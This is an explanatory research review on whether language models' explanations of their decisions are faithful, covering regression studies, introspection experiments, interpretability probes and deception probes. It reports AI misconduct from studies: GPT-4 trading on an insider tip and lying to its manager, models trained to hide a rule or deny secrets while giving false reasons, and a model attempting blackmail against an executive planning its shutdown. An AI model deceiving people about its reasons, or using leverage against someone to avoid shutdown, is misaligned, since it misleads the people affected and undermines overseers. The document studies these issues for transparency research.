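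Many of the remaining mismatches occurred when the two leading attributes were close. Freedman and Toni also recalculated the decisive attribute for the option that the model actually chose. The model named a different attribute 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two were closest, compared with 11.0% in the quarter where one was furthest ahead.

The regression could be wrong, so the researchers tested it on 314 cases in which the stated and recovered attributes differed. Removing the recovered attribute from the descriptions changed the model's choice in 59.2% of these cases, compared with 36.0% for the stated one. Some choices would have changed anyway, because the models weren't fully consistent when given the same problem again. But the difference is good evidence that the regression usually identified the more influential attribute.

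Writing out their reasoning before choosing raised the match rate for three of the four model families. The rate fell for the fourth, Ministral, but the tests with and without written reasoning used different versions of that model, and its choices also became harder to predict. None of the models named reasons at random. When the researchers replaced one attribute with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the models gave it as a reason in at most 0.3% of cases. Their stated reasons were plausible and often correct, but we would expect the same from sensible guesses.

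An organisation can use the same kind of analysis without asking the model for reasons. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 pairings of invented freelancers and projects. A weighted sum of the freelancers' attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores, and the largest penalties were for too little experience and no history on the platform. These weights describe the procedure the model actually applied, which is what EU law requires an explanation to cover. But they are averages over many freelancers, and the analysis can detect only the influence of factors that the researchers chose to vary.

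### Influences missing from the reasoning

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for influences that nobody had thought of. One language model reads a few applications and suggests features that might affect the decision. For each feature, the system then produces two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without, and compares the decisions. It reports an *unverbalized bias* if the feature makes a statistically significant difference but the written reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Here, "bias" means any systematic effect, fair or unfair.

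The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the debt ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. In hiring, gender and race effects of about 3 to 5 points favoured women and Black candidates.

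Because these effects are small, an explanation that leaves out religion is roughly right for most applicants. An advantage of 3.7 percentage points means about 37 extra approvals per thousand applications. The explanation is seriously wrong for the few applicants whose outcome depended on religion, but nobody can tell from the model's reasoning who they are. Even if the model reaches opposite decisions when only the religion is changed, religion may not be the cause, because the model might have decided a borderline case differently on a second attempt anyway.

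Asking a model about its general policy can be even less informative. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) studied immigration decisions made by language models. The models' stated policy was that gender should not count, but their choices slightly favoured women. That policy described how such decisions ought to be made, which a model can easily learn from text, and it tells an applicant little about how the model decides.

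The reasoning can also be unrelated to the decision. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a loan-underwriting model to follow a hidden rule that had nothing to do with whether the applicant could repay. The model followed the rule for every applicant in the test, but its visible reasoning nearly always justified the result from the applicant's finances. All the applicants were borderline, so it was easy to argue for either decision. Because the researchers trained the model to behave this way, the experiment doesn't suggest that ordinary lending systems do. But it does mean that a coherent argument from an applicant's finances is weak evidence that the decision was based on them.

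### What a correlation means for one applicant

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, obtained more encouraging results by giving models preferences they couldn't guess. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary characters. One character, Macbeth, chose between flats using random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height. The training data included his choices but not the weights.

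The researchers used each model's later choices to estimate how heavily it actually weighed each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighing each one. The table shows the correlation between the reported and estimated weights, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
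| Trained model reporting its own weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The further training used half the characters, and the researchers tested the models on the other half. The training also improved reports about kinds of decision that the preference training hadn't covered, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This second improvement matters more for applicants, because an off-the-shelf model that screens them may use weights that nobody deliberately gave it. For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues cite 0.80 as the highest correlation observed in people.

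A correlation of r means that the reports account for r² of the variation in the weights, which is 25% at 0.5 and about 56% at 0.75. For an applicant, it is more useful to know how often the system would put two criteria in the right order. If the actual and reported weights follow a joint normal distribution (the two-variable version of a bell curve), the probability is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

or about 67% at 0.5 and 77% at 0.75. The weights in this experiment were spread more evenly than a bell curve, so these are approximations.

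Suppose a candidate has a month to improve an application, and a hiring system's report gives a certificate more weight than another work sample. At a correlation of 0.5, this ranking is right about two times in three, compared with one in two for a coin toss. That would be a useful improvement across thousands of candidates, but it is a poor basis for one person to decide how to use a month. Errors in the estimated weights tend to lower the correlation, so the reports may be somewhat more accurate than these figures suggest.

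Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models produced their reports by introspection. Training a model on Macbeth's choices may also have taught it to describe Macbeth's tastes, in which case the description would match the choices because both came from the same training. This makes no difference to a candidate while the two match. It would matter if a developer later changed how the model decides, because a learned description might stay the same.

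### Whether a model can observe its own states

*Privileged access* is knowledge of one's own states that an outside observer with the same public evidence could not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without observing their own behavior. If a language model had this kind of access to its decisions, its self-reports could reveal things that no study of its outputs would show.

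Researchers disagree about what counts as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which an accurate report of an internal state is introspective if that state helped cause the report. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues object that this definition would include a patient who reads a thermometer and correctly reports a fever. They require the process behind the report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

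In experiments, four models wrote a sentence and then classified their own temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, as high or low. They nearly always chose "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at classifying their own temperature than at classifying another model's from the sentence it wrote. They apparently inferred the setting from the text, as any reader could.

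Before Plunkett and colleagues trained them, the models could hardly guess the new weights, so common sense doesn't explain the trained models' reports. Song and colleagues' definition suggests a further test. Each report was an average of ten answers, so an outsider could ask the trained model to make ten choices and estimate its weights from those. If the outsider's estimates were as accurate as the self-reports, the self-reports would still be convenient, but they wouldn't demonstrate privileged access.

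Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria. For a lending system that says "I refused you because of your debt ratio", they would require the following:

- Accuracy: the debt ratio really did lead to the refusal.
- Grounding: the report depends on that influence, so the system would have named savings if savings had decided the case.
- Internality: the dependence runs inside the model. Rereading its own refusal letter doesn't count.
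- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that the debt ratio influenced it, and the report comes from this, not from a mere impulse to produce the word "debt".

Lindsey used *concept injection* to test whether models can detect changes in their own activations. He recorded a model's activations as it prepared to talk about a word, subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to its activations in an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, before it had written anything that could give the answer away. The standard Claude models never claimed to notice anything in 100 trials without an injection.

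A second experiment is closer to the question "Why did you tell the applicant that?" Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and then wrote the model's reply himself, for example "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually said it was an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, it more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the reply didn't have this effect.

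The model therefore judged whether it had meant to say something partly from a record of its earlier state. That is better than rereading the transcript, but the record can be misleading, and the model's explanation was made up. An AI examiner might be right that it meant to ask about landlords and still be wrong about why.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) think such experiments establish less than they seem to. For introspection, they require both privileged access and second-order computation, meaning the model must represent facts about its own states and not merely use those states. They compare this with software, where every program uses values in memory but only some can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold would detect tampering reliably without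 monitoring itself in this sense.

Singh and colleagues first challenged experiments in which a model is given sentences with labels that researchers have computed from its activations, and must predict the label of a new sentence. Simple classifiers with access only to the input words did at least as well as the models, so this level of success doesn't require access to the activations. In one version, the labels originally reflected whether a sentence described wrongdoing. When Singh and colleagues shuffled these labels so that they no longer corresponded to anything in the text, the models did little better than they would have by always choosing the more common label.

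Singh and colleagues also extended Lindsey's first experiment with a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) often reported an injection, even when instructed to distinguish injection from prompting. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detected something unusual, not that someone had changed their internal states. They couldn't test the Claude models, because only Anthropic can alter those models' activations. In their summary, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) raises another doubt because it argues that models can detect an anomaly but can't identify the concept.

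Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task to meet some of these objections. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a fixed text, or injected nothing, and the model had to name the place or answer "none". Three open-weight models named the right place in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten places. Injecting random patterns of the same size didn't produce this result, so the models weren't just reacting to the size of the disturbance.

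The researchers also found part of the mechanism. A small group of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another, influenced whether the model reported a change. One or two other heads helped select which place it named.

These results have limits too, since Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in preliminary trials. The models also raised false alarms, and in one version of the task Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection. Still, the accuracy on injected trials is hard to explain without some access to the models' internal states, because the text was the same every time.

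Zou and colleagues don't accept that detecting anomalies is an alternative to introspection. Under Lindsey's criteria, noticing an internal change can count as introspection if the report depends on that change in the right way, so the disagreement is partly about definitions. For a lending system, though, the narrower objection matters most, because "something unusual happened" doesn't help an applicant who wants to know whether debts or savings led to the refusal. Whether models without special training have privileged access also remains open. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026) states that its results neither support nor contradict it.

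### Not knowing a reason and hiding it

A model can also give a false explanation when it has the right one. *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes an early example. GPT-4 played a stock trader under pressure to make money and received an insider tip that company policy forbade it to use. It often traded on the tip and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. Its private reasoning had referred to the tip, so it hadn't overlooked the real cause.

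In a newer example, from bargaining experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the bread seller claimed a much higher minimum price than the one in its prompt. In both cases the information was in the model's context, which makes concealment much easier to identify than when a preference exists only in the model's parameters.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment. The researchers inserted into a model's written reasoning an instruction to leave something, such as Einstein, out of its answer, along with a reason. Some reasons were mild, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as hatred of humans. As the title indicates, the inserted reasoning affected what the models wrote, but they didn't mention its influence in their outputs.

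This may be concealment, but there are two other possible explanations. Some chat systems delete a model's written reasoning before the next message, so a model questioned later may no longer have the passage in its context. A model that still has it may treat the planted reason as someone else's, which would be accurate because an experimenter wrote it.

Varying how embarrassing the influence is would help to separate these explanations. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses six kinds of hint that steer models towards a wrong answer, and two of them could serve this purpose: a professor's opinion and an answer key that the model supposedly saw without permission. If a model lacks access to what influenced it, it should omit the two about equally often, provided that both are equally prominent and change its answer equally often. Suppose, for illustration, that it omits the professor's opinion from 60%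 of its accounts and the answer key from 90%. Lack of access alone couldn't easily explain that difference. But the model could still be avoiding an unpleasant topic out of habit, without representing what the reader would conclude from it.

An experimenter could also change who is asking. Suppose a system tells applicants that their work history decided the case, but tells an auditor, who has permission to see everything, that a gap in employment did. If the recovered weights match the second answer, the system had access to the reason and withheld it from applicants. If both answers are wrong, it becomes more likely that the system lacked access to the reason, though it may also be hiding it from the auditor. Plunkett and colleagues' further training suggests another check. If a little practice at accurate reporting greatly improves a model's answers, even about preferences it didn't practise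 on, the model probably had usable information that it wasn't reporting. It wasn't necessarily hiding that information, since it may not have learned how to answer such questions.

An AI can withhold a reason without being dishonest. An AI examiner instructed to keep its marking scheme confidential can tell a student that it may not discuss the scheme. The student then knows that something is being withheld, and an appeals board can ask for it. If the examiner invents a reason instead, the student may revise the wrong material and the board may review the wrong decision.

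### "I knew that would help them" and "I did not realise"

Suppose an investigator asks the AI examiner why it prompted the economics student about landlords. It might answer "I knew that would help them" or "I did not realise." Either answer could come from a record of what the examiner represented at the time. It could also come from rereading the transcript, which clearly shows that the question helped, or from a habit of agreeing or apologising when someone sounds critical.

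Rereading is the easiest of these to check, because another model can do it too. If a different model reads the same transcript and explains the hint equally well, the examiner's explanation gives no sign of privileged access. The investigator could also use Lindsey's method and insert the landlord question into an exam where the examiner was about to ask something else. Suppose that in 70% of the exams where the examiner asked the question itself, it claims to have known the question would help, and that it claims the same in 60% of the exams where the investigator inserted the question. The claim then raises the odds that the examiner asked the question itself by a factor of only about 1.17. It is even weaker evidence of foresight, since the examiner might have asked the question without expecting it to help.

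The same words are stronger evidence if the examiner wrote them before it asked the question. A private note such as "she has missed supply, so I'll ask about landlords" shows that the student's gap and a way to fill it were in the model's context when it chose the question. That is good evidence for the content and recipient criteria, and also for consequence if the note predicts that she will take the hint. It doesn't prove that the note caused the question, as the underwriting model's irrelevant reasoning shows. To test that, the investigator could change the note to say that the student had already covered supply and see whether the examiner still asked about landlords.

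"I did not realise" is harder to use as evidence. In Lindsey's experiment, the standard models were reliable when they claimed to notice an injection, but they missed about 80% of injections. If half the trials had contained an injection and every miss had been a denial, about 44% of denials (0.8/1.8) would have been wrong. Examiners may have different error rates, but if a model often fails to report its own states, its denial is weak evidence that a state was absent.

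The statement "I did not realise" can also be accurate about the exam without excusing the system. An examiner with the explicit-to-applied gap may not have worked out what its question would reveal until someone asked, although it could have done so beforehand. But if its private note had already described the question as a hint, the statement would be false.

An investigator can study why the examiner gives hints in the same way that Freedman and Toni studied choices. The investigator could run several hundred exams, independently varying how upset the student sounds, how much the student already knows and how strongly the instructions stress fair marks, then fit a regression to whether the examiner gives a hint. If the examiner says it gave hints because students were struggling with the material, but the regression shows that its hints depend mostly on an upset tone, the operator should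 act on the regression. If the explanations match the regression across many exams, including some with combinations of these factors that are new to the examiner, they deserve some trust for exams of that kind.

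## Evidence from inside the model

A regression can show what an examiner's hints depend on, but not whether the examiner represented what each student would learn from them. Researchers who have the model's files can look for that representation directly by recording and altering the model's activations.

### How a probe works

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. For example, a researcher might train one to investigate whether an AI examiner represents that a student already knows about supply.

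1. The researcher collects several hundred exam transcripts and labels each one according to whether the student knows that landlords offer fewer flats at a lower rent.
2. The model reads each transcript, and the researcher records its activations just before it would write the next question. The result is a long list of numbers, x.
3. The researcher finds weights w and a constant b that bring p = σ(w · x + b) close to 1 for students who know and close to 0 for the others. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1.
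4. The researcher tests the probe on new transcripts.

A probe can score well by learning the answers itself instead of reading them from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. ELMo couldn't have encoded the random tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorising which tag went with which word.

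| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, as in the steps above | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes did equally well on the real tags, but the neural network could memorise almost anything, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but criticises the control task used here. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas its random tag never changes, so the task rewards pure memorising in a way that real language doesn't.

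A control task also doesn't detect a probe that has found the wrong feature. If students who know about supply write longer answers, the probe may be measuring length rather than knowledge. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that accuracy on data like the training data can't distinguish a probe that measures the intended feature from one that measures a correlated feature. The researcher needs transcripts in which length and knowledge don't go together, such as long answers from students who don't know about supply.

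Even a probe that reads the right feature doesn't show that the model uses it. To show that, the researcher has to intervene, for instance by adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model runs. If the examiner relies on this feature, it should now treat an ignorant student as one who knows about supply. The researcher should also test a random vector of the same size, because any large disturbance might change the output.

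### What another person believes

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) applied these steps to two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. In one of the stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The model reads the story followed by a statement about the milk, and the probes predict whether Noor believes the statement and whether it is true.

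| Statement | Noor saw the swap | Noor didn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | True for Noor, true in fact | False for Noor, true in fact |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | False for Noor, false in fact | True for Noor, false in fact |

In this design, Noor's view depends on the combination of the statement and what she saw, so a probe that only detected the words "does not see" would do no better than chance.

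In Mistral, many attention heads encoded whether the statement was true. Most heads carried no usable information about the character's view, but probes could read it from a group in the middle layers with over 80% accuracy. The researchers then pushed the best heads towards "true for the character, false in fact" and asked the models what the character believed.

| Share of right answers | Mistral before | Mistral after | DeepSeek before | DeepSeek after |
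|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character is mistaken | 33% | 66% | 47% | 74% |
| Character is right | 95% | 85% | 73% | 63% |
| Both versions of the same story | 31% | 58% | 37% | 38% |

Random directions changed these figures very little. The last row matters most, because the researchers applied the same push to every story, including those in which the character saw everything. A push that only made the model call people mistaken would improve the first row and worsen the second, and DeepSeek's results look much like that. Mistral gained far more than it lost. It apparently had usable information about the character's view, but its information about the facts normally had more influence on its answers.

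The effect on predicted behaviour was smaller. When Zhu and colleagues applied the directions they had found using belief questions, Mistral's accuracy in predicting what a character with a false belief would do rose only from 30% to 40%. This resembles the explicit-to-applied gap, although these models are far weaker than current ones.

Later work broadly supports the finding. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that attention heads in a model that processes video also encode a character's beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a study by Bortoletto and colleagues, who found that representations of belief become more reliable with model size and with training to follow instructions. But the representation of other people's beliefs shifted with changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter, while the representation of the facts stayed fairly stable. If this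 holds for AI examiners, one could represent its marking scheme reliably but misjudge what a student knows because the student phrased something unusually.

### Probes for deception

To deceive someone, a speaker must intend to give them a false belief. A probe that detected this intent would therefore detect a state about a message's effect on its recipient. *Probing and Steering* describes a test by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which the model states the same fact after a system prompt that describes the model as either honest or deceptive. Any difference in the activations must come from the prompt.

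Probes that detect deception inside a model may not be detecting an intention to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model told to be deceptive may just play a deceptive character, without trying to make anyone believe anything false. When asked about the scenarios in MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, the larger and newer models mostly found them unconvincing. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) concludes that its probes do detect intent, not particular content. However, it also found that different kinds of deception need different probes, which would be surprising if all kinds shared one representation of misleading a listener.

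Deception probes can also fail when only the style of the text changes. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied Google's Gemma 3 models and traced this failure to the probes' narrow training data. After training on varied styles, the probes reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on new styles. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance.

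*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a failure that matters more for research on disclosures. The researchers trained probes to detect whether an answer was true. Probes trained only on conversations in which the model complied scored near zero when it was being deceptive, but probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 at the final layer. A score near zero means the probe reliably got true and false backwards, like the readers who nearly always picked the wrong story in the secret-word experiment. When a model always answers truthfully, what is true and what it is about to say are the same, so a probe can learn to detect the second instead of the first without losing any accuracy.

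A probe for the effects of disclosure would have the same problem. In ordinary exams, the information the operator calls confidential is also what would do damage if students learned it. A probe trained on such exams could reach perfect accuracy by detecting only the statement "this is confidential".

### Secrets that a model uses but denies

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word without ever writing it. Another gave advice suited to a woman, or in a second version to a man, but claimed not to know the user's gender. A third followed encoded instructions that it wouldn't reveal. A smaller model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret.

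On ordinary questions, words that the researchers extracted from the model's activations helped the auditor in most settings. Words extracted the same way from the original model, before it had learned a secret, generally did not help, so the information came from the training.

When a prompt directly demanded the secret, the best methods used only text, and the auditor succeeded with them more than 90% of the time for the gender and encoded-instruction models. Reading the activations was less useful. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a request without internally accessing the secret, and this was especially common for the model with the secret word. Such a refusal depends on recognising a type of question, and the model could produce it without considering what the answer would reveal. An AI examiner that declines to describe its marking scheme may work in the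 same way.

The experiment has limits as evidence about deployed systems that make decisions about people. The researchers trained the secrecy in directly, and nobody in the tests could gain or lose anything from the secrets. In an early version of the study, all the training data related to the secret, which left traces that made the secrets unrealistically easy to read. A probe trained on a specially prepared examiner could succeed for the same reason.

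### Concepts that a model could put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to mention, whether or not it does. Their method, the Jacobian lens, doesn't need labelled examples. For each layer ℓ of the model, it computes

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at position t in the text and h_final,t′ is the final-layer activation at the same or a later position. The derivative measures how a small change at one point affects what the model is about to write, and E averages this over a thousand texts. Multiplying a new activation by J_ℓ and then by the model's output weights gives a score for every word in the vocabulary.

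The researchers mostly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. When Claude was asked to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" component with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked in 70% of 50 such problems.

The swaps did not affect every task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout regardless of what the researchers asked it to do. After they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke lines at the right length although no number appeared in the readout.

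An AI examiner's knowledge of a student could be divided in the same way. The examiner might use one representation to report what the student knows, but choose its exam questions by an automatic process that doesn't use that representation. Correcting its reports would then leave the exam questions unchanged. The exam questions could also depend on the student's knowledge in a way that the examiner can't report.

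Gurnee and colleagues also provide some support for Holtzman and West's suggestion that a secret word leaks into stories because avoiding a word requires attending to it. When they told a model to ignore a concept while it copied an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared in the readout more often than when they didn't mention it, though less often than when they told the model to think about it.

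The result most relevant to whether models understand the value of information comes from a test in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an office assistant, finds emails about an executive's affair and learns that the same executive plans to shut it down. While the model was reading the emails, before it had written anything, the readout included "leverage". This suggests that the model registered how someone could use the information. It doesn't show that "leverage" influenced what the model did, because the researchers didn't remove that concept by itself.

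When researchers removed concepts such as "fake" and "fictional", which indicated that the model had recognised the test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. The model's representation of its own situation had therefore affected how it used someone else's secret. In the other 167 runs it still didn't attempt blackmail, and it often reasoned that blackmail was wrong, so recognising the test wasn't its only reason to hold back.

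### Altering the effect of a message

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, intervened on how models respond to strategic messages. Pairs of small models played ten-round games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In some games, they exchanged one-sentence messages before each move. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they don't directly change the payoffs or commit players to a move. Across all the games, players changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

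For two of the models, the researchers compared activations after messages about mutual benefit with activations after messages that put the sender first. The difference gave a direction d, which they removed from the activations h each time the model chose a move:

h′ = h − (h · d)d.

In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing this direction at layer 22 of 28 raised the rate of switching from 6% to 70%. The model kept alternating between moves but was still confident about each one, so its choices had not become random. Removing the corresponding directions at layer 18 or earlier had no clear effect.

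The model's play clearly depended on something in this direction. That may not have been the messages' meaning, because the two kinds of message also favoured different moves. The researchers also didn't try removing random directions for comparison. Most importantly for disclosures, they tested only how the model responds to messages, not how it writes them. A decider has to anticipate what someone else will do after reading a message.

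### What a representation of strategic significance would have to do

Suppose an AI examiner's instructions say that its marking scheme is confidential, and a probe finds a state that is active whenever the scheme comes up. That state could be just a label, rather than a representation of V, the strategic significance of a message. The table compares what we should expect to see in each case when the message is that mentioning supply earns a mark.

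| Who receives the message | Confidentiality label | Representation of V |
|---|---|---|
| A student in the exam who has forgotten supply | Active | Negative |
| A student in the exam who has just explained supply fully | Active | Near zero |
| An appeals board, after the exam | Active | Near zero |
| A student revising a week before the exam | Active | Positive |

A more detailed label, such as "confidential from students", would give the right result for the appeals board but not for the two students who could safely receive the message. The student who asks during the exam which sentences they could delete is the opposite case, because answering would do harm even if no instruction had called the answer confidential.

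A researcher could record the state's strength z in many such cases and fit

z = α + βC + γV,

where C is 1 if the instructions call the information confidential and 0 otherwise. For a pure label, γ should be about zero. The estimate means something only if C and V vary independently, and the researcher would have to vary the setting and the student's knowledge independently too. Otherwise the probe might just read the word "revision". As in the story about Noor, no single detail should be enough to work out the answer.

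The state must also affect what the model does. If the researcher changes it from negative to near zero during an exam, the examiner should ask about landlords more readily and give full credit for the reply, because it now treats the question as having given nothing away. A confidentiality label might affect the choice of question, but there is no obvious reason for it to affect the mark. Making the state negative in a revision session should stop the examiner from giving useful hints.

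A model might work out V each time from what the student knows, what the question reveals and whether marks are at stake, without having a single state for it. So failing to find a single direction for V wouldn't prove that the examiner lacked understanding. But changing one of those three things, such as the student's assumed knowledge, should still change both the questions and the marks.

None of the works cited here tests these requirements in a system that judges people. Zhu and colleagues come closest. They found a representation of what someone else believes, separate from the facts, and altering it changed the models' answers. But the models only read about Noor and answered direct questions about her beliefs or actions. They didn't have to decide what to tell her, and nothing they said could change what she did.

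A researcher could adapt the experiment by replacing Noor with a student and measuring both the examiner's answer to "Does the student know about supply?" and the next question it asks. If the intervention changed the answer but not the next question, the examiner would have a representation of the student's knowledge that it could report but didn't use when deciding what to disclose.
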